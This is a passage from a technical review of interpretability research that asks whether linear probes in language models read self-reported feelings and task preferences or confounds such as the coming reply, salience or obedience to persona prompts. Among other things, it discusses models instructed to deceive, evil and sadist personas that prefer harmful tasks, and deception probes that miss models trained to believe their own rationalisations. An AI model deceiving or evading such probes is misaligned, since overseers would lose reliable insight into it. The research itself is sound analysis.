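rating = Σ i × P(i)

where P(i) is the probability of answering with digit i. This picks up small differences that a single sampled digit would hide.

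They read the probes at four positions. "Prior" is the average over the model's last reply before the rating question, and is the state that a rating should ideally reflect. "Post" is the single token that opens the answer. Since Prior is an average and Post is one token, they added two single-token controls. "Start" is the token that opens the last reply before the question. "Next" is the token that opens the following reply in the real conversation, so it differs from Post only in that it comes after the user's ordinary next message instead of the rating question.

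The table shows how many standard deviations the rating rises when the probe reading rises by one, averaged over the eight models and adjusted for the turn.

| Concept | Prior | Start | Next | Post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The probe's output correlates with the rating mainly after the model has processed the rating question. Reading a single token doesn't explain why Post differs, since Start and Next are also single tokens and give results much like Prior's.

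At Prior, 13 of the 32 combinations of model and concept had a significant positive association, and in those the probe explained 2.0% of the variance in ratings on average. At Post, 19 combinations did, and the probe explained 13.6%. Both averages are inflated because they count only significant results. Over all 32 combinations, the probe explained 1.0% at Prior and 8.4% at Post. Between the first and last turns of a conversation, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose, while the corresponding probe readings before the question fell.

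### What the question changes

The rating question also shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from Next to Post. A question about the length of the last reply, which mentions no feelings, shifted them by the same amount. Readings at the start of two consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between Next and Post was only 0.12.

Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking disturbs the state the researcher wants to measure, but the probes may simply be responding to the format of the coming reply. All of their questions, including the one about length, follow the same template and require a single digit, whereas an ordinary message calls for a few sentences of prose. Post, where the model is about to output a digit, therefore differs from Next in reply format as well as in the question. Two results fit this explanation. On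 average, all six questions shifted a given probe in the same direction, whatever their topic. Readings at Post also typically varied only a fifth as much as readings at Next, as one would expect if every vector there mostly reflected the same kind of upcoming answer.

Format can't be the whole explanation, because each rating tracks the probe much better after its own question than after the others. The wellbeing rating had an association of 0.33 with the probe after the wellbeing question but only 0.07 after the question about length. The probe at Post therefore picks up something specific to the rating, which could be a feeling that the model uses to choose the rating or could be the rating itself. The model calculates the probabilities of the digits from the vector at this token, so a probe on a middle layer there reads a partly finished calculation of the answer. Martorell and Bianchi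 concede in their discussion of limitations that probes at Post may conflate affective states with "representations of the rating itself".

To separate the effect of a question's subject from the effect of its answer format, researchers could add a question that needs a digit but has nothing to do with the conversation, such as how many legs a spider has, and a question about feelings that calls for a sentence. If the spider question moves the wellbeing probe by three standard deviations and the feelings question barely moves it, the probe is responding to the coming digit.

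Martorell and Bianchi also pushed the activations along each probe, and the ratings followed in 25 of the 32 combinations. They repeated this at different parts of the prompt for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the change in rating, in points, between pushing towards the low end of a concept and towards the high end.

| Concept | Throughout | Only before the question | From the question onwards |
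|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 1.36 |

Except for focus, changing the earlier state barely changed the rating, although it moved the probe readings over the last reply by at least nine times their normal standard deviation. This is strong evidence that this model doesn't use the earlier state that the probes measure when it rates itself. It is weaker evidence that the later state is a feeling, because pushing a partly formed answer towards a higher number would also raise the rating.

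### Ratings that match the wrong probe

If a model's happiness rating reflected its happiness, the rating should match the wellbeing probe better than the other three probes. But ratings were most strongly associated with their own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with about 8 when the probes are randomly reassigned to the concepts. For example, Llama 8B's wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Similarity between the probes explains little of this, because their directions mostly differ and their readings are often nearly uncorrelated.

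The ratings were also not very specific to the model. When the researchers asked the model how happy or focused the user seemed, its answers were almost as closely associated with its self-ratings as its answers about "the assistant" were, and more closely in the case of focus. A model could produce all of these ratings from a general impression of how the conversation is going.

Asking how the model had felt while writing its last reply, rather than how it felt now, raised the association with the earlier state by 0.05 at most. Larger models didn't do better on this, though they distinguished more clearly between themselves and the user. The results may not hold for the strongest current models, because the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, the researchers compressed all eight models to save memory, and none could reason before answering.

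The timing problem applies to work on stronger models. Anthropic compared emotion probes with the ratings that Claude Mythos 5 gave when interviewed about its circumstances. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.4 in absolute value, with "refreshed" at 0.40 and "exasperated" at −0.37. Anthropic took the probe readings from the turn in which the model gave its rating, so these correlations could partly reflect the answer it was about to give. Readings from before the model was asked for a rating would be a better check on its self-report.

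Gilg and colleagues apply their preference probe to prompts that never ask the model to choose, so a partly formed answer to the measurement question can't explain the probe's score.

### A greeting from the welfare team

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 includes another result where probe readings may reflect the coming reply. The researchers asked the model questions about its circumstances and took emotion readings at the token that opens its reply. The readings became more positive when the researchers added a sentence beginning "Hello, this is an interview from the Anthropic Model Welfare team". The card's text does not state the size of the change. Anthropic notes that the change is consistent with interviews in which models say they feel positively about its welfare work.

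Any of three effects of the greeting would raise the probe readings. The probes may be responding to the wording, which is friendly and includes the word "welfare". The greeting also identifies who is asking, and a model that recognises a welfare assessment may prepare the calm, appreciative answer it learned in training to give in that setting. Or the model may be in a more positive state in some deeper sense.

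Anthropic's choice of position makes the coming reply a particularly likely explanation for the probe readings. According to a footnote, the researchers often read the probes at this token because earlier work showed that readings there predict the emotions in the upcoming response. This helps someone anticipate how a model will respond, but it makes the readings less useful as independent evidence about what the response reports. Anthropic also warns in the card that the probes respond to surface meaning and context.

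The researchers could narrow this down by testing the same greeting from a billing team, to see how much of the effect comes from politeness, and a curt note that mentions the welfare team, to see how much comes from knowing who is asking. They could also have another model rate the emotional tone of the replies. If the greeting raises the probe readings no more than the change in the replies would predict, the probes add little to what the replies already show. Reading the probes at the end of the greeting would show whether anything had changed before the model knew what question it had to answer.

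### Reading earlier and controlling for the reply

The simplest remedy is to apply the probe before the model has anything to answer. For ratings, that means before the rating question. For task preferences, it means at the last token of the request instead of at the layout tokens after it. Researchers can then compare the scores at the two positions. If a probe trained at the earlier token does almost as well, the later probe probably wasn't relying mainly on the coming refusal. A large drop is harder to interpret, since the model may not have finished processing the request by the earlier token. Moving the probe earlier also can't remove all information about the reply, because the model can start to prepare one while it is still processing the request.

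Another approach is to make the model's reply the same for every task. The researcher could present each task as a message that somebody else sent and ask the model only to confirm that it has read it, so that the next word is always "Yes". If the probe still ranks the tasks by utility, it isn't just reading the reply. If the ranking fails, the probe may have been reading the reply, or the model may have stopped evaluating tasks that it doesn't have to do, and this test can't distinguish the two.

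Researchers can also leave the prompt alone and control for the reply statistically. They would estimate how likely the model is to refuse each task, then control for that with a partial correlation, as in the earlier example with difficulty. The numbers below are invented, and the probe has the same headline score in both cases.

| | Mostly something else | Mostly refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and utility | 0.87 | 0.87 |
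| Probe and refusal probability | −0.70 | −0.95 |
| Utility and refusal probability | −0.70 | −0.87 |
| Probe and utility, controlling for refusal | 0.75 | 0.28 |

The probability of the first word is quick to compute but can mislead, because a reply that opens with "Sure" may still turn into a refusal. Sampling whole replies is better but noisy: with ten samples per task, the standard error of the refusal probability can be as high as 0.16. This error leaves some of the effect of refusal uncontrolled. The same analysis should include the length and tone of the replies, since refusal is only the most obvious feature of a reply that a probe might predict.

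### When predicting the choice is not an error

Controlling for refusal can also remove some of the real preference signal, because a model may refuse a task out of a strong preference against it. A high partial correlation is therefore good evidence for the probe, but a low one doesn't show that the probe has failed.

Some people would go further and deny that predicting the reply is a mistake. On one common view, preferring one thing to another is just being disposed to choose it. Gilg and colleagues fit their utilities to choices, so on this view the utilities describe the preferences completely, and a probe that predicts the choices detects the preferences. Refusing is a choice too. If a model reliably declines to write ransomware, it would be odd to say that a probe that detects the coming refusal has missed the model's preference.

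This view is correct but incomplete, and it makes a refusal signal a much less serious confound than prompt length or option order. But how a model replies to one prompt can differ from what it would choose between two. Suppose a model refuses a harmless question because it contains the word "kill", yet picks that question over a tedious formatting job when offered both. A probe that reads the coming refusal gives the question a low score, while the model's choices give it a higher utility. There is also no reason to expect a refusal signal to rank two maths problems that the model would gladly solve, although the model may reliably choose one over the other.

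A probe that reads a decision the model has already made is good enough if the aim is to predict behaviour without running thousands of comparisons. Gilg and colleagues need more than that, because they are looking for a representation that helps cause the choice. They separately address a related worry that their vector tracks obedience to a persona prompt.

The defence doesn't extend to ratings of feelings. A model's choice of a task can be part of what its preference consists in, but a happiness rating of 7 is supposed to report a feeling that existed before the model was asked. A probe that reads only the rating the model is about to give will match it every time, even if there is no feeling to report.

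## Changing the preference while the task stays the same

Most tests for confounds change the text of a task. Researchers can also keep the task the same and change the model's preferences, usually with a system prompt (instructions that come before the user's message). A model that has read "You adore cheese" picks tasks about cheese more often. The tasks still have the same topic, wording and difficulty, so a probe that reads only the task gives them the same scores as before. If a prompt exactly reversed a model's preferences, the invented maths detector's correlation with utility would go from 0.8 to −0.8.

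A long system prompt may raise or lower all of a probe's scores at once, so the test has to compare tasks with each other. Suppose a probe's score for task t in context c is

s(t, c) = f(t) + g(c)

where f depends only on the task and g only on the context. Then for any two tasks, 1 and 2, and any two contexts, A and B,

[s(1, B) − s(2, B)] − [s(1, A) − s(2, A)] = 0

If the result clearly differs from zero, the score depends on how the task and the context combine. A probe that reads preferences could produce this result, but so could one that measures how many words the task shares with the prompt. The test can therefore rule out a probe that reads only the task, but not one that compares the task with the prompt.

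The prompt also has to actually change the model's preference. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told seven models to be deceptive and judge statements incorrectly. On simple statements, Llama 3.1 8B went from 97% correct answers to 10%, but Mistral 7B only went from 96% to 92%, so it mostly ignored the instruction. A preference probe that didn't react to a prompt the model ignores would be right. Researchers therefore need to measure the model's choices again under each prompt, as Gilg and colleagues did.

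### From a stated like to one changed sentence

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes the simplest test. Gilg picked eight subjects, including cheese, gardening and rainy weather, and for each wrote one prompt that makes the model love the subject and one that makes it dislike the subject. Each subject also had six tasks. For every task, Gilg compared the change in how often Gemma chose it with the change in the task's probe score. The two changes correlated at 0.95 on tasks about the subject in the prompt, and at 0.65 on all tasks. Gilg and colleagues later found that the result also holds for Qwen.

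The correlation of 0.95 mostly shows that the scores moved in the right direction. Suppose positive prompts raise the model's choices by 1 unit on average and negative prompts lower them by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. A score that depends only on whether the prompt was positive or negative would reach a correlation of 0.96 without predicting which cheese task gains most. The comparison of whole rankings is more impressive. Gilg fitted new utilities under each prompt, and they barely correlated with the default ones (0.11). The probe was trained only on default preferences, yet its predictions correlated with the new utilities at 0.63.

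Next, Gilg tested competing preferences by putting the subject inside another type of task, such as a maths problem about cheese. With prompts that mention only the subject, the correlation on the relevant tasks was 0.86. Another version used 24 combinations of subject and task type, each with two opposing prompts. One prompt might have the model love cheese and find maths tedious, and the other the reverse. The correlation was 0.88. Both prompts in a pair name both topics and contain one like and one dislike, so to tell them apart a probe has to connect each attitude to the right topic, rather than just count positive words or mentions of cheese.

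The smallest change is one sentence in a ten-sentence biography. For example, the model's character is fascinated by TED talks on AI in one version and finds them painfully dull in the other. The researchers compared the probe's scores under the two versions for 50 tasks. On Gemma, the task that matched the sentence ranked first in 36 of 40 comparisons and second in the other four, each time behind a similar task. On Qwen, it ranked first in 26 of 28, and both exceptions involved the same maths problem. By chance, it would rank first in about one comparison in 50.

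Gilg and colleagues argue that any descriptive probe should be unable to detect this edit. That is true of a probe that reads only the task. But a probe that compares the task with the prompt should detect it easily, because the changed sentence names the task's subject and is the last one in the biography.

### An evil persona

One test uses a persona prompt for Damien Kross, a character who takes pleasure in suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. The researchers ran it on their 500 harmful requests and the matched harmless ones, again with a compliant response already written into the model's turn, and read Gemma's probe at the end of that response. They did the same with the text-encoder baseline. The table gives the average score for the harmful requests minus the average for the harmless ones.

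| | Ordinary assistant | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 | 5.67 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 | 2.22 |

The change of sign matters because a persona prompt might just disturb the activations and shrink all differences between tasks, which could bring a gap close to zero but couldn't reverse it. As a control, the researchers used Aura, a persona that believes it has subjective experiences and has no taste for cruelty. Aura narrowed the gap without reversing it.

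The reversal is incomplete, since +1.15 is much smaller than 4.52. The probe may read a mixture of a fixed harmfulness feature and an evaluation. If the evil persona exactly reverses the evaluation, the fixed feature contributes about 1.7 to the original gap and the evaluation about 2.8, because the two contributions add up to 4.52 and differ by 1.15. More than a third of the probe's original response to harm would then be descriptive. Alternatively, Gemma may not have fully adopted the role. In one example, Gemma refused to answer as the evil persona when asked what makes a meaningful life.

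The reversal also appeared only on Gemma and only at the end of the response. At the end of the user's request, the evil persona narrowed the gap on both models without reversing it, and the same happened on Qwen at the end of the response. Shrinkage could explain these three results. For Gemma, the researchers trained the probe at the end of the request, so the clearest evidence comes from a position not used in training. The vector may have a consistent meaning across positions, or the result may depend on something particular to the end of the response, such as whether the response is in character.

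Political statements gave a different pattern. On Qwen, switching from a Democrat persona prompt to a Republican one reversed the ranking of partisan statements. On Gemma, the gap between the two parties' statements was large under the Democrat prompt and close to zero under the Republican one.

The encoder's failure to reverse on harm counts as evidence because the encoder did reverse on true and false statements when the prompt included an instruction to lie. That instruction is a special case, though, because it changes the answer the model is about to give. Long and colleagues found that linear probes can read this answer just before the model says "True" or "False", under truthful, neutral and deceptive prompts. A probe that reads the coming answer would therefore also reverse when the model is told to lie.

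An instruction to state the opposite is also easier to apply than a personality. To reverse its ranking of harmful tasks, a model has to infer that Damien Kross would enjoy writing a phishing email. Gemma may make this inference better than an encoder with less than a third of its parameters. A fairer baseline would be a probe on another large language model that reads the whole conversation as someone else's transcript. If that probe's ranking of the tasks also reversed, it would show that a capable model can tell what the character likes, not that the model playing the character evaluates anything.

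### Seven personas and one probe

For a broader comparison, Gilg and colleagues chose six personas with clearly different preferences. Besides the evil persona and Aura, they used a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. They measured Gemma's utilities for the same 6,000 tasks under each persona and in its ordinary assistant role. Then they applied the assistant's probe to activations recorded under each persona prompt.

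The evil persona's utilities correlate with the assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that perfectly predicted the assistant's utilities would also correlate with the evil persona's at −0.146. The actual probe correlated with them at +0.243. The researchers conclude that it reads something the two personas share.

This argument has a small gap. The probe's scores don't match the assistant's utilities perfectly, and the mismatch could happen to line up with the evil persona's utilities. Since the probe's scores correlate at 0.867 with the assistant's utilities, a probe that ignored the persona prompt could in principle have a correlation of up to about +0.37 with the evil persona's utilities. To reach 0.243, though, its scores would need a correlation of about 0.75 with the evil persona's utilities among tasks that the assistant likes equally, which is hard to believe. The researchers could check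 this by correlating the evil persona's utilities with the probe's scores for the same tasks without a persona prompt. If that correlation were also close to 0.24, the persona's activations would have contributed nothing.

Probes beat the same kind of baseline in all 42 combinations of training persona and test persona, but noise in the utilities weakens this evidence by lowering the baseline. Suppose two personas have identical preferences, and repeated measurements of each correlate at 0.8. Their measured utilities then correlate with each other at 0.8, but a probe that reads the shared preference exactly correlates with either set at √0.8, or about 0.89. It beats the baseline without tracking any difference between the personas. Noise can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one, so the evil persona provides the strongest evidence for the probe, although a correlation of 0.243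 explains only about 6% of the variation in that persona's utilities.

The probes are also strongly biased towards the persona they were trained on. Across 30 combinations of personas that leave out the assistant, a probe's scores had an average correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the persona the model was playing, and 0.67 with those of the persona the probe was trained on. For example, a probe trained on the mathematician still largely predicts the mathematician's choices when the model plays someone else. A probe that partly reads the topic would produce this pattern. The scores correlated less with the assistant's utilities, at 0.375, so the bias doesn't seem to reflect a default self that persists under every role.

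Training on several personas reduces the bias, because topic predicts preference less reliably when one persona loves maths and another avoids it. With 2,000 training tasks in total, the average correlation on a persona left out of training rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four.

The result for the evil persona differed between studies. In the earlier study, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.16 with the utilities of the same character, Damien Kross, whom that report calls a sadist. The two studies used different training sets and read Gemma at slightly different tokens and layers. A probe trained on another villain reached 0.68 on the sadist in the earlier study, so a linear probe could read the sadist's preferences from the activations, but the assistant's probe had not learned to do so.

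Another result makes it harder to use persona tests to identify the real preference direction. Gilg and colleagues found a second direction after removing the preference vector. It failed on new topics and looked like a confound, yet on 20 persona prompts it predicted utilities nearly as well as the preference vector, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. Either the second direction contains more than a confound, or a confound can predict utilities well on most persona prompts. Results for the third direction suggest that the choice of personas matters a lot. Its correlation averaged about 0.50 on personas with positive interests and 0.16 on prompts that explicitly invert the model's usual preferences.

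### Matching words and noticing topics

All of the prompts in these tests name things that the model should like or dislike. "You adore cheese" names cheese, the evil prompt lists threatening messages, sabotage and manipulative schemes, and the mathematician's prompt lists proofs and competition maths. A probe could therefore predict the model's choices by detecting whether the prompt describes the task's topic favourably.

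Simple versions of this explanation fail. A probe that only counts shared words would give cheese tasks a higher score after "You hate cheese" too, but the scores fell. The opposing prompts also rule out a probe that adds up shared words and general positivity without connecting them. The probe could still be reading text features, but it would have to link "adore" to "cheese" and "cheese" to the task, which is fairly sophisticated.

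One way to test whether a probe reads preferences or text features is to use prompts that imply a preference without naming its object. A character who "grew up above a creamery and still misses the smell" should like cheese tasks, although the prompt never mentions cheese. A second prompt could mention someone else's love of cheese without giving the model a preference, such as "Your sister adores cheese." If this second prompt raises the probe's score for cheese tasks but doesn't change the model's choices, the probe is matching attitudes in the text to the task.

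A related explanation is that the probe might detect salience, or how prominent a topic is in the model's processing, since mentioning cheese makes cheese tasks stand out. The dislike prompts are strong evidence against this as a complete explanation, because hating cheese makes it just as prominent as loving it. The biographies are also evidence against it, because both versions of each one name the target task's subject.

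Salience is harder to rule out for the evil persona. Its prompt is mostly about harm, while the Aura prompt doesn't mention harm, so Aura is a poor control for salience. A better control would be a fraud investigator persona who thinks about scams all day and hates them. If the harmful requests still scored far below the harmless ones for the investigator, their higher scores under the evil persona would not be due to salience alone.

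Another kind of probe provides some evidence on both explanations. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual answers from false ones. They replayed conversations in which the model takes on a role, for example by claiming to be conscious or to have spiritual powers. The probes' ranking of factual and false answers reversed on questions about the subject of the conversation and stayed roughly the same on general science questions. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed the ranking on questions about the story. A story about a conscious language model had more effect, but much less than the role-play.

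The stories also introduce the relevant words and make the topic prominent, so playing a role seems to have an effect that these don't explain. The probe measured factuality, so the result may not carry over to preferences, but the same design would work for them. A researcher could describe Damien Kross in a story, ask Gemma to continue as its ordinary self, and see whether the preference vector still favours harmful requests.

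### Obedience to the prompt

A more serious objection is that the vector might encode how well a task fits the prompt's instructions, rather than how much the model prefers it. A persona prompt is effectively an instruction to favour certain tasks. The vector's score would then rise for cheese tasks after "You adore cheese", fall after "You hate cheese" and reverse under the evil persona, just as it would if the vector encoded a preference.

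Lampinen and colleagues ran into the same problem. After a short prompt announcing "opposite day" and two example questions with false answers, their first factuality probe ranked false answers above true ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. They suggest that these probes may track "what behavior the model thinks is correct", which normally coincides with being truthful and ethical. A probe's output can therefore change with the context even if the probe was not trained on preferences.

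Their remedy was to add opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled with the real facts, so that the probe had to find a direction that stays the same when the instruction changes. A preference researcher can't copy this directly, because preferences should change when a persona prompt works. But the researcher could add prompts that ask the model to adopt a preference and fail to change its choices. Each task would keep its old utility as its label, and the probe would be wrong if its predictions followed the prompt.

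Several results from Gilg and colleagues count against a simple obedience explanation. They trained the main probe without any system prompt, on tasks that the user requests in the same way. The instructions give the model no reason to prefer fiction to data tables, but the probe predicts that it does. The vector also separates true from false statements without a persona prompt. When the researchers pushed the activations strongly along the vector, the model sometimes turned down work as beneath it, which a more obedient model should not do.

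These results don't exclude a broader version, in which the vector encodes how well an action fits the role the model is playing. Harmful requests don't fit the role developers train the ordinary assistant to play, so the broader version also explains the default results. It would also explain why the clearest reversal appeared at the end of a completed response, where a cruel reply is in character for Damien Kross and a kind one is not. The prompt tests can't settle this, because they change the context along with the preference. Gilg and colleagues list their reliance on prompted personas as a limitation.

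The explanations make different predictions about prompts that don't change the model's choices. The table shows what each predicts for the scores of cheese tasks.

| Prompt | Matching attitudes in the text | Salience | Obedience | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You adore cheese", and the model chooses it more | Up | Up | Up | Up |
| "You hate cheese", and the model chooses it less | Down | Up | Down | Down |
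| "Your sister adores cheese", and choices stay the same | Up | Up | No change | No change |
| "You adore cheese", but the model ignores it | Up | Up | Up | No change |

The published tests cover the first two rows. Prompts that the model ignores are particularly useful because only a preference should stay the same under them. Mistral's response to the deceptive instruction suggests that such prompts are not hard to find. A researcher would need to check that the model had understood the prompt, perhaps by asking it to describe the character it had been given.

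Even with perfect data, people could disagree about whether a probe score is correct. A clerk might hate filling in forms and still do it first out of duty. A model playing this clerk would have a high utility for forms, but someone who thinks preferring a task means liking it would call a high probe score a mistake.

### Characters trained into the weights

The best way to keep the context fixed is to change the model instead of the prompt. Developers can fine-tune a model on examples of a character until it behaves like that character without instructions. Each task's text is then identical for every character, so a text encoder would give it the same score, and there is no persona prompt to match or obey.

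Gilg and colleagues used eleven publicly available versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with its own character. Ten have traits such as sarcasm, remorse or a love of poetry, and one hides malice behind advice that looks helpful. The researchers trained a probe on the ordinary model and applied it to each character's activations. For all eleven characters, the probe predicted the character's utilities better than the ordinary model's utilities did.

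For the ten benign characters, noise in the utilities could again explain some of the advantage. The researchers also picked the best of five layters separately for each character, which favours the probe. The malicious character is more informative. Its utilities correlated with the ordinary model's at −0.14, but the probe's predictions correlated with them at 0.25. Both numbers are close to those for the evil persona on Gemma, and this time neither shared words nor an instruction in the prompt can explain them. When a reader of the first report suggested the experiment, Gilg replied that transfer was worse for characters that differ more from the assistant.

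A test on Qwen failed. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,485 examples to make it a sadist, and it then picked the harmful task 78% of the time. The table shows how well each probe predicted each set of utilities.

| Source of the probe | Ordinary assistant's utilities | Fine-tuned sadist's utilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 0.94 | −0.10 |
| Fine-tuned sadist | 0.05 | 0.71 |

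The sadist's preferences are clearly present in its activations, but not along the direction that the assistant's probe reads. This also counts against the obedience explanation, because the researchers measured the fine-tuned model with a sadist persona prompt in place, and a vector that tracks obedience to persona prompts should have followed the sadist persona.

Gilg and colleagues compare the two low figures with the 0.4 to 0.7 typical for prompted personas. By the standard they use elsewhere, the right comparison is the correlation between the two sets of utilities. If that correlation were −0.5, a score of −0.10 would still beat the baseline, but the probe would be of little use for predicting what the sadist prefers.

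The researchers tried only one training recipe, and fine-tuning may have changed the activations in ways unrelated to preference. They also suggest that smaller models may use one shared representation for all characters, while larger ones have enough capacity to keep them separate. If so, the success on Llama and the failure on Qwen would both be real, and results from small models would be weak evidence about the largest ones. Fine-tuning the same character into models of several sizes from one family would test this.

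Deception probes have a similar weakness. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a model trained to lie with one trained to believe its own rationalisations. Probes detected the first but missed the second, which had not learned to hide anything and whose text lacked the internal conflict that the probes depend on. If a preference probe fails in the same way after fine-tuning, its scores could still look normal after the model's choices change. Developers would then have to measure the choices again and retrain the probe after every model update.

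## Intervening on activations while the text stays the same

Persona prompts and fine-tuning change many things at once, so when a probe's score changes with them there are usually several explanations. Researchers can also leave the prompt and the weights alone and change the activations themselves. The usual method, steering, adds a chosen direction while the model runs:

x → x + sŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and s is the strength of the push. Adding ŵ automatically raises the probe's output, so researchers check whether the model's behaviour changes.

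If pushing a model's activations along a direction changes its choices, the later layers must respond to the push in some way. Prediction can't show this, because a probe can read a property that the model encodes but its later layers ignore.

### Pushing two tasks in opposite directions

Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma while it was choosing between two tasks. They added the preference vector at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other, at layer 23, with pushes of up to 6% of the average length of an activation vector. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time under the strongest push against it and about 99% under the strongest push in its favour. Steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other harmless. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

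The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing these results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but an effect this large is unlikely to depend on the limit they chose.

The effect in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* was much weaker. Gilg steered on 300 pairs for which Gemma's choices were not already one-sided. A push of 3% changed the choices by about 17 percentage points, compared with an average of −0.8 for random directions, and Gilg called the causal evidence weak. Much of the difference is probably due to the layer, because steering in the later paper works best between layers 17 and 26, and the first report's probe came from layer 31. The choice of pairs may also matter, because the 300 included some on which Gemma always picked whichever task came first.

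Another experiment suggests why layer 31 is too late. Gilg and colleagues recorded Gemma's activations at the token that closes the user's turn, then inserted them into a run with the same two tasks in the opposite order. This activation patching reversed Gemma's choice in 57% of 9,611 cases. When they patched one layer at a time, more than half of the choices reversed at layers 28 to 34, and almost none at layers up to 24 or from 35 onwards. Gemma therefore seems to process the two tasks at their own tokens first and then store a choice at the end of the prompt, where later layers use it.

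The model stores its choice partly as the chosen task's position in the prompt. On a smaller set of prompts, patching reversed 84% of choices when both runs had the same tasks, and still reversed 31% when the second run had two unrelated tasks. The preference probe can't be reading this position, because Gilg and colleagues trained it on single tasks.

Pushing only one of the two tasks had about half the effect of pushing both. When both tasks were harmless, a push against one could make Gemma avoid it completely, but a push in favour helped only a little. The researchers suggest that Gemma already values most harmless tasks highly. A direction that encoded harmlessness would produce the same pattern, because a harmless task can't become much more harmless.

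Steering barely worked on Qwen. At the layer where the probe predicted utilities best, pushing activations along the probe's direction moved the share of choices by 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma, even though the Qwen probe was more accurate. Even pushes twice as long as the activation vector moved the share by at most 0.17. Gilg and colleagues point out that Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and that single-direction steering tends to be weaker on such models.

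This negative result comes from only ten pairs of tasks and six layers, and the layers may have been the wrong ones. Steering works on Gemma between about 27% and 42% of the way through the model, but the Qwen test included layers at 25% and 50% and none in between.

### What else would pass a steering test

Random directions are an easy control to beat, because in Gemma's residual stream they are almost at right angles to any direction the model uses. A random push of 6% typically moves the activations along any particular direction by less than 0.1% of their length. Beating this control shows that the result isn't due to disturbance in general, but nearly any direction the model uses could beat it.

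The invented maths detector might pass a steering test too. If a model prefers maths problems because they are maths problems, making a task look more like maths to the model should make it choose that task more often. Steering can show that a direction influences choice, but it can't show that the direction represents a preference, because the reasons for a preference also influence choice.

Tone is a particularly likely alternative, because making a task seem pleasant also makes a model more likely to choose it, as the "blissful" vector did in Claude. Lu and colleagues found that one direction can change several kinds of judgement. When they pushed Qwen2.5-14B along the axis they had found in its verdicts on value statements, it judged news headlines more positively and chose words like "correct" over "incorrect" more often, while its choices between "apple" and "banana" stayed the same.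 When they pushed it away from the right answer, it also defended false claims. For example, it justified placing "ice" before "house" in the alphabet by writing that "i" comes before "h".

Researchers might have called this axis a preference direction if they had tested it only on choices, or a sentiment direction if they had tested it only on headlines.

A larger effect also doesn't make a direction more likely to encode preference. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Gemma-2-9B choose 1, 2 or 3 to win that many points, in prompts that attached pleasure to choosing 2 or pain to choosing 3. They then pushed the last token's activations along the difference between the average activations for the pleasure and pain prompts. The strongest pushes changed the log odds of "2" over "3" by +0.94 and −1.56. To check their method, they also pushed along the difference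 between the model's output weights for the two digits, a direction that simply promotes one answer over the other. This changed the log odds by +49.8 and −59.2.

Their pleasure direction is also confounded. The prompts always paired pleasure with 2 and pain with 3, so the direction may partly encode which number the prompt singled out.

Steering is more informative when the model plays a character with reversed tastes. Gilg and colleagues applied the same vector under six persona prompts, and on average the steered task's share of choices went from about 5% to 95%. Under the evil persona, Gemma picked a harmless task over a harmful one when they steered it toward the harmless task. If steering only made a task seem kinder or more cheerful, it should put off a character who enjoys cruelty. The result is therefore some evidence that the vector doesn't just represent tone or harmlessness, although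 Gemma doesn't always stay in that role, and the assistant's usual tastes may have contributed.

The persona results don't rule out that the direction means "this is the task to work on", which would make the model choose the pushed task more often whatever the character liked. A researcher could test this by asking the model which task it would rather skip. The model should name the pushed task less often if the direction encodes preference, and more often if it only makes a task stand out.

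Researchers could also test tone directly. They could build a tone vector t, of length 1, from cheerful and bleak wordings of the same tasks, subtract its share from the preference vector,

w′ = w − (tᵀw)t

and steer with w′ and t separately at equal strength. If t controlled choices as well as w did, and w′ did much worse, the original effect was probably due mostly to tone. It would also help to ask the model which of two tasks has the more cheerful wording while steering with w. A preference direction should affect those answers much less than it affects choices.

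### Injecting valence behind identical words

Steering can also affect a model's choices through the text it writes. If steering makes a model write gloomily about something, the model may later avoid that thing because of what it wrote. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, separated this effect from any that leaves no visible trace in the text. They steered with a valence vector, built from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states, rather than a preference vector.

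Each session uses two zones with meaningless labels, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Over twelve turns, six for each zone, the researchers tell the model which zone it is in and have it write a few sentences about its experience there. They steer the model only while it processes and writes about one of the zones. Then they switch steering off and ask the model which zone it wants to continue in.

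The key-value cache lets steering affect this choice even after the steering has stopped. At each layer, a language model computes a key vector and a value vector for every token. When it processes a later token, it uses the keys to compute a weight for each earlier token, then adds up the values with those weights. The cache stores the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Steering changes the activations that produce the keys and values, so two caches can differ even if they come from the same text.

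Berg and Kaiser measure the choice as a margin,

m = log P(steered zone) − log P(other zone)

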